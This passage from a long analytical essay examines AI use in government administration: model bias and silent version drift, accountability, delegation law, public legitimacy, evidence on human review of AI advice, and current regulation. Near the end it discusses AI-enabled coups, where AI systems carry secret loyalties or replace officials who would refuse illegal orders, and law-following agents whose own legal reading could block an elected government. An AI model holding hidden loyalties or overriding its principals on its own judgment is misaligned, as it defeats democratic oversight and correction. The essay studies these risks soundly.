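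Those models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials. The form of the question shifted the answers in every configuration, although a model that approves of an action should also deny opposing it. Some models favoured a particular word or position on the page, and some favoured an affirmative verdict however Huang labelled it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), all seven models tested gave different advice depending on whether the same odds were presented as gains or losses.

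Huang got more reliable judgements by letting a model write its decision freely and having another model classify the text. For benefit claims, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes using a language model only to extract the facts from a file. A separate network with one node for each legal condition would work out eligibility. Lawyers could check the conditions against the statute, and a claimant could dispute a single one, though the language model could still get the facts wrong.

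### Policy changes without a vote

When a prompt leaves a political choice open, the model makes it, and different models choose differently. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide Spain's and Germany's social budgets among 12 areas. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% on average and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 25.6%. On a budget of $390 billion, the difference is about $69 billion a year. Over six identical requests, DeepSeek-V3 gave Spanish health care between 7% and 24%.

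The study also reports that the models gave pensions only about a third of their real share, which it puts at 40% to 45%. This comparison is less convincing, because some of the gap arises from the models' 12 areas including education, justice and the environment, which the study's breakdown of real spending leaves out. A finance ministry would also tell the model what pensions the state already owes. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, since all four had the same instructions. These differences could influence officials who only want a first draft. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, which the study cites, people who talked to a politically slanted model moved their own budget choices towards its slant.

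An agency could compare a model's political leanings with those of elected parties before using it. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) does this by having models vote on real parliamentary motions. But the result applies only to the version tested, and the provider can change the model afterwards.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured such changes in a simulated investment fund. Models from several providers decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after Facchini tested four models in September 2025, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by only about four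 fifths as much. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

Other tests have found sharper changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Using a dated version should prevent this, because providers are supposed to leave those versions unchanged. However, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from one dated version of GPT-4o a month apart and attributes the difference to an unannounced update. This is a single case, and the effect fell to exactly zero in all eight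 repeats, which could also indicate a fault in the test.

Suppose a tax office uses a language model to decide who may skip late-payment interest because of hardship, and the model approves 60% of 10,000 requests a year. The provider then replaces it with a model that is better at almost everything but applies a slightly stricter standard of hardship and approves 50%. A thousand more people a year now pay the interest, although the statute and the prompt haven't changed. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids this, because the model changes only when the agency replaces it.

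The Arkansas ruling that required public notice of the care algorithm could also apply to a prompt that sets people's hours of care. It would be harder to apply to an AI provider's update, because the agency may not know its policy has changed until refusals start to rise.

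## Who answers for the decision, and who holds the power

Suppose a provider replaces a tax office's language model with a slightly stricter one. The new model wrongly refuses to waive late-payment interest for a taxpayer who spent a month in hospital. The minister did not know about the update, the caseworker only sent the letter, the tax office did not change its prompt, and the provider does not know the taxpayer exists.

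*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, publishing an algorithm is only transparency, because nobody has to answer questions about it. Consulting the public before a launch is participation, because there is no conduct to judge yet.

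| Who might answer | Who can demand an explanation | What can happen to them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Parliament, the press, voters | Loss of office | Rarely knows about one decision or a software update |
| Tax office | Courts, auditors, an ombudsman | Must reverse the decision or pay compensation | Taxpayers provide the money |
| Caseworker | A superior | Discipline | Had no power over the result |
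| Provider | The tax office, under its contract | Loss of payments or the contract | Usually owes the taxpayer nothing directly |

The taxpayer would do best to start with the tax office. So many people contribute to an official decision that outsiders struggle to tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Holding the whole organisation liable avoids this problem and gets the taxpayer's money back, but it gives individual officials little reason to take more care. Making the minister answer for everything is also simple, but often unfair. Judging each official on their own contribution is the fairest method but also the slowest. For example, Australia's anti-corruption investigators reported on Robodebt in 2026, about 11 years after some of the conduct.

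A forum can also hold every member of a body responsible for what the body does. Bovens finds this hard to justify except in small groups such as cabinets. This approach might suit the board of Kazakhstan's state fund. The human directors would then answer for decisions settled by the AI member's vote, which would give them a reason to examine its advice before the vote.

The software itself is poorly suited to being held accountable. A model can produce an explanation and answers to a court's questions, and the agency can switch it off, which somewhat resembles a sanction. But accountability also works in advance, because people who expect to answer for a decision tend to take more care over it. A program does not process a tax return more carefully because a tribunal might criticise the result. If adding an audit warning to its prompt improves the output, the person who wrote the prompt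 took the precaution.

### Mistakes that nobody could foresee

Some philosophers think that learning machines create cases in which no human is fairly to blame. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. An ordinary machine's instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
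3. A machine that goes on learning changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody, therefore, had enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works rather than a defect. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines.

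The argument does not fit most government systems so far. People wrote the rules for Robodebt and for Arkansas's care hours, and Amsterdam's model did not keep learning during its pilot. An agency can also predict that there will be errors even if it can't predict a particular one. A tax office that lets a model handle 10,000 requests knows that some answers will be wrong. It can owe the people affected an explanation and a refund even when nobody deserves blame, and a legislature can make it compensate them without proof of fault, as many countries do for injuries at work.

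Something close to the responsibility gap appears when a provider updates a model without knowing that a tax office uses it to judge hardship, and the office doesn't know the model has changed. Each has half of the knowledge that Matthias requires for responsibility, though they could agree to share it.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes almost the opposite danger, that somebody with little control gets most of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

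At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank, and the operators concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the managers had ignored recurring filter problems and the designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

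A caseworker who signs whatever a model recommends could end up in the same position, and laws that require a human to take part will create many more such jobs. But there is less evidence of this from government than from aviation or nuclear power. The Robodebt inquiries pursued department heads and other senior people, not the compliance officers who applied the averaged figures. Those inquiries had years and thousands of documents, whereas Elish is partly concerned with how the press explains an accident in its first weeks. Junior staff are probably most likely to be blamed inside the agency, where a manager can discipline a clerk long before any inquiry begins. A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had the information, time and authority to correct.

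### Making the software a legal person

Legislators could try to fill the gap in accountability by making an AI system a legal person, as companies are, so that it could own property, sign contracts and be taken to court. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

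The practical argument for making an AI system a legal person is that a victim could sue one defendant, backed by compulsory insurance, without having to find out which engineer or official made the mistake. The main argument against it is that when a court punishes a company, the people in it lose money or jobs, but a program has no people in it. The program's owner could give it few assets and let it take the blame. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised this objection in a 2017 essay, *Of, for, and by the People*.

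The practical argument for legal personality is even weaker in government, because the victim can already sue the state, which can pay. Any damages against the tax office's model would come out of the tax office's budget. Legal personality also would not give the model any power to decide. A bakery company is a legal person, but it cannot issue tax assessments. Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella as a program without legal capacity, but even with that capacity, Diella would need a law to give it a minister's powers.

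AI systems might one day have interests that deserve protection. That would be a reason to give them rights, but it would hardly justify letting an agency pass its liabilities on to them.

### The case for delegation

Keeping a human institution answerable still leaves open how much it may hand over to AI. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that American constitutional law can allow a good deal of delegation, including some rules and rulings that a machine-learning system produces automatically.

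Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this can be as loose as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs something far more precise, an objective function that states mathematically what it should maximise. Courts also dislike it when the government hands public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no business interests. Officials choose the options it compares and can reject its answer or turn it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to the thermometer that a food inspector uses to set a safe temperature for storing fish. In a case about who could own local radio stations, a court let the federal regulator rely on a private company's audience measurements because the regulator still made the decision.

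Their argument on due process uses the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to go wrong, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. An accurate algorithm has a low risk of error and saves money. They concede that *Goldberg v. Kelly* might still bar its use in deciding state welfare benefits, because that ruling lets recipients appear in person before the official who decides.

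The thermometer is a good comparison for measuring something that officials have already defined, but "hardship" has no agreed scale. The claim about precise goals is also less convincing for language models, because an official can use one without specifying any objective, as DOGE did when it asked about diversity without defining it. Software has no business interests, but the contractors who run it may have them, as in Medicare's pilot.

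Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to defer to an agency that read a vague statute as permitting automation. As Caputo notes, the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so an agency now takes a bigger risk if it automates under a statute that doesn't mention computers.

### Inconsistent officials and consistent errors

Another argument for delegation is that human officials treat similar people differently. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (Sunstein, 2023) calls this unwanted variation "noise". One judge grants asylum less often than a colleague, another is sceptical of benefit claims based on depression but not of those based on chronic pain, and a third is harsher when tired. Sunstein says an algorithm gives the same answer every time.

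That is true of a formula but not of every language model, as DeepSeek-V3's shifting budgets for Spanish health care showed. Consistency is also only part of accuracy. When several officials judge the same case, the average of their squared errors has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the average decision is from the right one, and noise is how widely the decisions spread around that average. Suppose a disabled person needs 40 hours of care a week, but half of the state's nurses would give them 34 hours and the other half 46.

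| | Hours given | Bias | Noise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 34 or 46 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| Formula A | 32 | −8 | 0 | 64 |
| Formula B | 37 | −3 | 0 | **9** |

Formula B improves on the nurses, but formula A does worse than they do despite being perfectly consistent. Robodebt's averaging was also consistent. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can be biased or make big mistakes, and recommends considering them where they make fewer errors than people. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he adds that they can perpetuate discrimination.

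*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) likewise compares the machine with existing human decision-making instead of with perfection. This is the right comparison, but an agency can make it only by measuring both, and most of the agencies described here did not. Disagreement among humans also has a practical advantage, because someone refused by a strict official may get a more lenient one on appeal, whereas running the same formula again repeats the same mistake.

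Caputo draws some tests from administrative law for deciding what to delegate. The subject of that paper is the use of AI to govern AI, and it describes its analysis as preliminary, but the tests carry over fairly well:

- Has the legislature limited the task to a specific purpose, and kept some matters for humans?
- Does the system give reasons and follow a set process that outsiders can check?
- Can the people affected contribute, and does the system have to take account of what they say?
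- Does an accountable human accept or reject the most important results?

Calculating interest on a late tax payment would pass easily, but DOGE's choice of which humanities grants to terminate would not, because DOGE had no legal authority over the grants and the termination letters concealed the real reasons.

### What automation does to hearings and rules

Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software bypasses the procedures that justify delegating power to agencies. American law gives the public a say when an agency makes a rule, and gives an individual a hearing when the agency applies it. Programmers often change a rule, usually by accident, when they turn it into code, and the software then applies the new version to everyone without public comment. The people affected may receive notices that don't explain the new version, and hearing officers tend to assume that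 the computer is right.

Citron uses the same *Mathews* test as Coglianese and Lehr but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, because finding out how a program works is expensive and a single claimant gains little from it. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to examine the code, the claimant stands to lose $6,000, and the examination has a 10% chance of revealing an error in the claimant's favour. The expected benefit is $600, so a court would refuse the examination. But if the program has decided 5,000 such cases and the same error would affect them all, the expected benefit is $3 million.

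Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to apply the test to one case or to the whole program. Courts usually review one case at a time. Class actions and inspections before launch are two ways to examine the whole program.

Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that agencies should adopt tools only when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy. Legislatures give agencies power partly because officials are supposed to know more about the subject. Arkansas officials undermined that justification when they testified that they did not understand their own algorithm. Read strictly, though, the standard might rule out a routine, harmless program that only saves money.

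### Rule by systems that citizens cannot follow

Most of these objections would disappear if the software were accurate and agencies repaired their procedures, but the one in Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* would remain. An "algocracy" is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in and understand public decisions.

Danaher adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by experts. If good outcomes make a government's decisions legitimate, and one group is best at achieving them, then it seems that group should rule. Applied to algorithms instead of experts, the same reasoning leads to rule by algorithm. Danaher avoids this conclusion by holding that legitimacy depends partly on procedure. A court that treated witnesses cruelly would be unacceptable even if its verdicts were more accurate. Similarly, a government that people cannot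 understand or influence is less legitimate, however good its results. A human supervisor does not help much if the system is too complex for the supervisor to second-guess. Danaher thinks it would be wrong to give up the benefits of these systems but doubts that people can keep up with them, and ends fairly pessimistic.

But most citizens cannot follow a central bank's economic models either, and few think this makes interest rates illegitimate. They rely on outside experts to criticise the bank and on elections to replace the government that oversees it. On this view, opacity is harmful when it stops checks like these from working. This argument is good where a decision affects everyone, because a few experts can argue on everyone's behalf. It is weaker for someone who has lost a benefit and cannot appeal without knowing why.

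Danaher's concern also applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. Robodebt's calculation required only division by 26, so people could have understood it if the debt notices had explained it.

### What the public accepts

Danaher asks what makes a decision legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether people regard it as legitimate, and argues that good performance does not guarantee that they will. Abiri cites research finding that people are more willing to accept even an unfavourable decision when the authority explains it in terms they can understand.

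Poll results depend on the question. In *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, 56% called the use of automated risk scores in parole decisions unacceptable. In 2021 IE University, in Spain, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI system. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, with 66% support in Spain and 69% opposition in Britain. With about 250 people per country, each national figure could be off by around six percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between Spain and Britain. The answers may reflect dislike of politicians as much as trust in AI.

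Experiments are more informative because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) gave 572 people descriptions of EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. Participants thought decisions by politicians alone left the most room for citizens to take part. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians' decisions, and tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

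*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and an understandable decision. This fits Abiri's argument and suggests that people object partly to bad procedure, which an agency can improve.

All of these studies took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so opinion may have changed since. They also asked about imaginary decisions, and someone who has just lost a benefit may see things differently. Sunstein expects approval to rise if agencies show that their algorithms outperform human judges. An agency might instead add a human signature because people accept joint decisions. Its approval would then depend on the public believing that the human was really deciding.

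### Officials who can refuse

Even when the public accepts automated decisions and somebody answers for them, automation can change who holds power. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, counts obedience among the advantages of automation and suggests that algorithms may prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that AI systems could instead be faithful to whoever controls them. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and if enough of them refuse, they can stop an illegal order. A leader who could replace these people with loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. Developers might also build secret loyalties into the systems.

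An official's refusal to carry out an order can matter even if someone else then carries it out. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office the following August. If software had carried out the order at once, no official would have resigned over it.

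There are several reasons to be less alarmed. Officials refuse less often than the argument might suggest. Robodebt continued for years after lawyers had questioned it, and the acting head of the humanities endowment told DOGE's staff that the decision was theirs. Officials can also use refusal to obstruct an elected government's lawful policies. And a coup needs soldiers or police, or machines that do their work, so giving a tax office a chatbot does little to make one more likely. But someone who controlled a tax office's choice of whom to audit could harass critics without giving an order that a human inspector might leak.

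Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. But a system that refuses as often as the average official would still be a weaker check than many officials. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, independently. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If ten copies of one model with the same 10% chance of refusing do the work, and all respond alike, the chance is 10%. Real officials influence each other, so 65% is too high, but one refusal can encourage others. The model would have to refuse about two thirds of such orders to match the ten officials. Whoever can retrain it could also remove the refusals from every copy at once.

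### Citizens whom the state needs less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of power that could happen without anyone plotting it. States respond to their people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff government offices. In the average rich country, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue. If AI systems did most of the work and the government taxed their owners instead, a general strike would do the government little harm. People could still vote, but they would have less bargaining power between elections. Each step towards this, such as automating an office that cannot find staff, could look sensible on its own.

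A state can treat people well without needing their labour. Few pensioners work or could fight, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote and because younger people care about them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. No state has yet been able to do without the work of most of its people, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave. Automating benefit offices would not by itself put a state in that position, which depends on what happens to work across the whole economy.

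AI could also give citizens some new leverage. The taxpayer who was in hospital, and everyone else the stricter model refused, could have a language model draft an appeal for almost nothing. A department cannot ignore 50,000 well-argued appeals as easily as Australia's ignored the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, although it could use another model to answer them.

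## Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most common safeguard is to have an official check the software's output. This is supposed to catch bad decisions before they harm anyone, whereas appeals correct them only afterwards. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that rely on this idea. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

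Green argues that human oversight mostly fails as a safeguard, because people accept bad advice and reject good advice. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overruled an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Giving reasons for a wrong recommendation can also make people trust it more. In Allegheny County, however, staff overrode many of the errors that their child-protection tool made.

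Green also objects that review rules shift blame onto the reviewer. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The case is a government example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

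### What happens when people check a machine's advice

Newer experiments show more precisely where review goes wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles a test of 45 difficult questions about food benefits. The caseworkers worked for non-profit groups that help people apply, so they don't decide claims themselves. Those without a chatbot got 49% right, while those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76%. But the caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

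The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly, depending on the advice they received. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often a chatbot must be right for its advice to do more good than harm.

| Questions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

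A mediocre chatbot helps people a great deal with hard questions, but on easy ones it can lead them to abandon correct answers they already knew. Only four of the questions behind these figures were easy, so the 81% is a rough but useful warning. In October 2026 the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a different test about the same food programme, scored 77%. Models probably do better than that on the easy questions, but an agency would have to check.

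In a more encouraging trial in Colorado, eight officials wrote follow-up questions about unemployment claims, sometimes starting from a language model's draft (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). The officials left the draft unchanged only 22% of the time. Quality reviewers, who did not know who had written what, preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts, so human review improved the output. On average, though, the officials were no faster or better with the model than without it.

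The officials in Colorado also had no backlog to clear. Reviewers preferred even the officials' unaided questionnaires to the ones the agency had actually sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. The extra time may explain this, but the officials, who had volunteered, may also have been unusually skilled, or careful because they knew they were in a trial.

Human review seems less dependable against discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a model that used both, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants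 followed the two models equally often. The first model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because people overruled it to suit their own preferences.

The European Commission, which proposed the EU's AI Act, ran an experiment on human oversight through its own research centre. Its EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Kaya and Bogers (2026) think that combining human experience with AI could reduce bias in hiring, but note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

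Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Participants in the Netherlands judged a teacher's performance after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a poor rating when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the rating came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in a third experiment, run shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. In these results, people's readiness to accept advice that confirms a prejudice is a greater danger than blind faith in computers.

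### When a second look adds mistakes

A reviewer can miss a wrong decision, and can also spoil a right one. Let e be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and w the share of right decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the 500 errors, or 200, but also wrongly change 3% of the 9,500 right decisions, or 285. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 500 to 585. If the model improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, and reviewers still correct 40% of the errors, the review will reduce errors only if they wrongly change fewer than about 0.4% of the right decisions.

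A system's mistakes become harder for reviewers to catch as the system improves. Agencies often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check its decisions.

This is a reason to use reviewers selectively rather than to remove them. They are most useful when they have information the model lacks, such as that a taxpayer was in hospital. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on sharing out humanitarian aid, proposes that software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". That rule would have prevented Michigan's system from issuing fraud findings alone, but it would not have been enough, because the state later reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had also handled.

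### What reviewers need

Small obstacles can discourage people from correcting a machine. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026), 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Government offices sometimes deliberately make it harder for staff to disagree with a program's advice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a program that advises caseworkers. Its entry in a public register stresses that the caseworker has the final say. Someone from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry cannot show whether caseworkers are too rushed to disagree, or must justify each disagreement to quality-assurance staff. If only disagreement requires a written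 report, caseworkers can finish their files faster by agreeing. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out several conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they may overrule the system, and they need to see its confidence level and limits when they decide. Their training should include cases that the system got wrong. Overruling it must not damage their careers, which can easily happen where managers judge them by how many files they complete.

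Training is only a partial remedy. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Reviewers can also be asked to record their own decision before they see the machine's. This improved results in experiments, but it gives up most of the time the software was meant to save.

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by secretly adding files with known errors to their caseload. This works for errors such as a wrong date or a misread payslip, but less well for questions of fairness or hardship, because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, nobody can show that a machine misled a reviewer without knowing what the right decision was.

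Checking files one at a time also misses errors that only show up across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system with three layers of oversight. One person judges each applicant and can ignore the AI's evaluation. Others watch the results across all applicants or check that the system meets its fairness requirements, and can switch the AI evaluation off. Arkansas had nobody in either of these roles. Each nurse saw a few odd results, and only the department could see the pattern, but its managers did not understand the algorithm.

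Green would move the main check to before adoption. An agency would have to justify the system in writing, with evidence that its reviewers can catch errors, and get democratic approval before using it. This would have exposed many of the weak systems described here, but it is less effective at stopping a harmful scheme that politicians like. Australian ministers promoted Robodebt as a way to be tough on welfare cheats, and a parliamentary majority might well have approved it.

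### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits and services. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern its data, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor it once it is on the market. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Lawmakers have since delayed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for some products.

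Apart from the delay, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt or the Arkansas formula, even if they had been used in Europe. Legislators had learning systems in mind, but simple arithmetic caused most of the harm in the cases described here.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, does not have this gap. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rule-based programs. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels:

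| Level | Effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A human |

The levels sensibly require more protection where the harm is greater. But a department scores its own project, and a lower score means less work for the department. The rule for the top two levels also relies on the human decision-maker, so it has all the weaknesses described above.

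The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but in April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum setting minimum standards for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet the standards, which include tests before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that fails to comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

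On paper, the memorandum covers more of the known failures than a simple requirement for human review. But it is an instruction from the president's budget office, so a later administration can withdraw it. It also does not govern the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of Medicaid. The Department of Veterans Affairs was already using DOGE's contract script when the memorandum came out.

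Public registers let outsiders find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can challenge it. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check described the process and the safeguards in some detail. Voluntary or weakly enforced disclosure tends to leave large gaps. In Australia, only four of the 23 agencies with permission to automate decisions disclosed doing so. A register would be easier to trust if an auditor compared it with agencies' software contracts, or if automated decisions had no legal force until the system was registered.

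### Preparing for mistakes

Reviewers and regulators will not catch every error, so an agency also has to limit the damage from those they miss. Most of the useful measures are inexpensive and fairly mundane.

- **Published rules and prompts.** Somebody who can read the formula can find the mistake in it. The main argument against publication is that cheats will adapt, which is a better reason to hide a few fraud indicators than to hide how a benefit is calculated.
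- **Fixed versions.** An agency can contract for a dated version of a model and repeat its tests before moving to another, so that a provider's update does not change policy unnoticed.
- **Logs.** For each case, the agency should keep the input, the rule or prompt, the model version, the output and any change an official made. The lawsuit over the humanities grants depended on records of this kind.
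- **Reasons.** A notice should give the facts and the calculation used in that person's case, which Robodebt's notices did not.
- **Appeal to a human.** The person who hears the appeal needs the power to change the result and access to facts that the software did not use.
- **Compensation.** Paying for errors automatically gives the agency a financial reason to prevent them.

Appeals vary widely in quality. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American systems and grades their appeals from 0 to 3. An appeal scores 0 if it is absent or a formality, and 1 if it exists but the claimant carries the burden and the cost. It scores 2 if it is effective and the agency suspends the penalty in the meantime, and 3 if the state also bears the cost of its errors. Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund while his protest was still open, so his protest did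 not meet the standard for a 2.

The difference between 1 and 2 matters more for automated systems because they can issue thousands of demands before the first appeal is decided. An agency could also let appeals stop the system itself, for example by suspending collection in every similar case once an independent tribunal has rejected its method three times. Such a rule would have halted Robodebt's averaging more than two years earlier.

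A trial period limits how many people a faulty system can affect, provided someone has decided beforehand what result would end the trial. Amsterdam did this reasonably well. A working fallback lets an agency act on a bad result. If the agency has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand, it will find it hard to switch off even a system it knows is wrong. Arkansas had no fallback when a judge barred its algorithm, so thousands of applications and reviews piled up.

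### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

All these measures depend on people in the agency wanting to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents themselves to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that work for a government. They mainly worry about an agent that is completely loyal to its user and indifferent to the law. They argue that the law can place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights.

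This would be most valuable for plainly illegal orders, such as an order to falsify a record or search a critic's tax file for something embarrassing. Human officials have a duty to refuse these, and it would be strange to replace them with software that has no such duty. But many of the disputes described here were about what the law was. In-house lawyers gave conflicting opinions on Robodebt's averaging, for example, and an agent would have needed some way to choose between them.

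If the agent accepts whatever the agency's own lawyers tell it, it adds little protection against an agency that is breaking the law. If it follows its own reading of the law, a private company's model can block an elected government's policy, and every copy will repeat any mistake in that reading. Someone outside the agency therefore needs to settle doubtful cases quickly.

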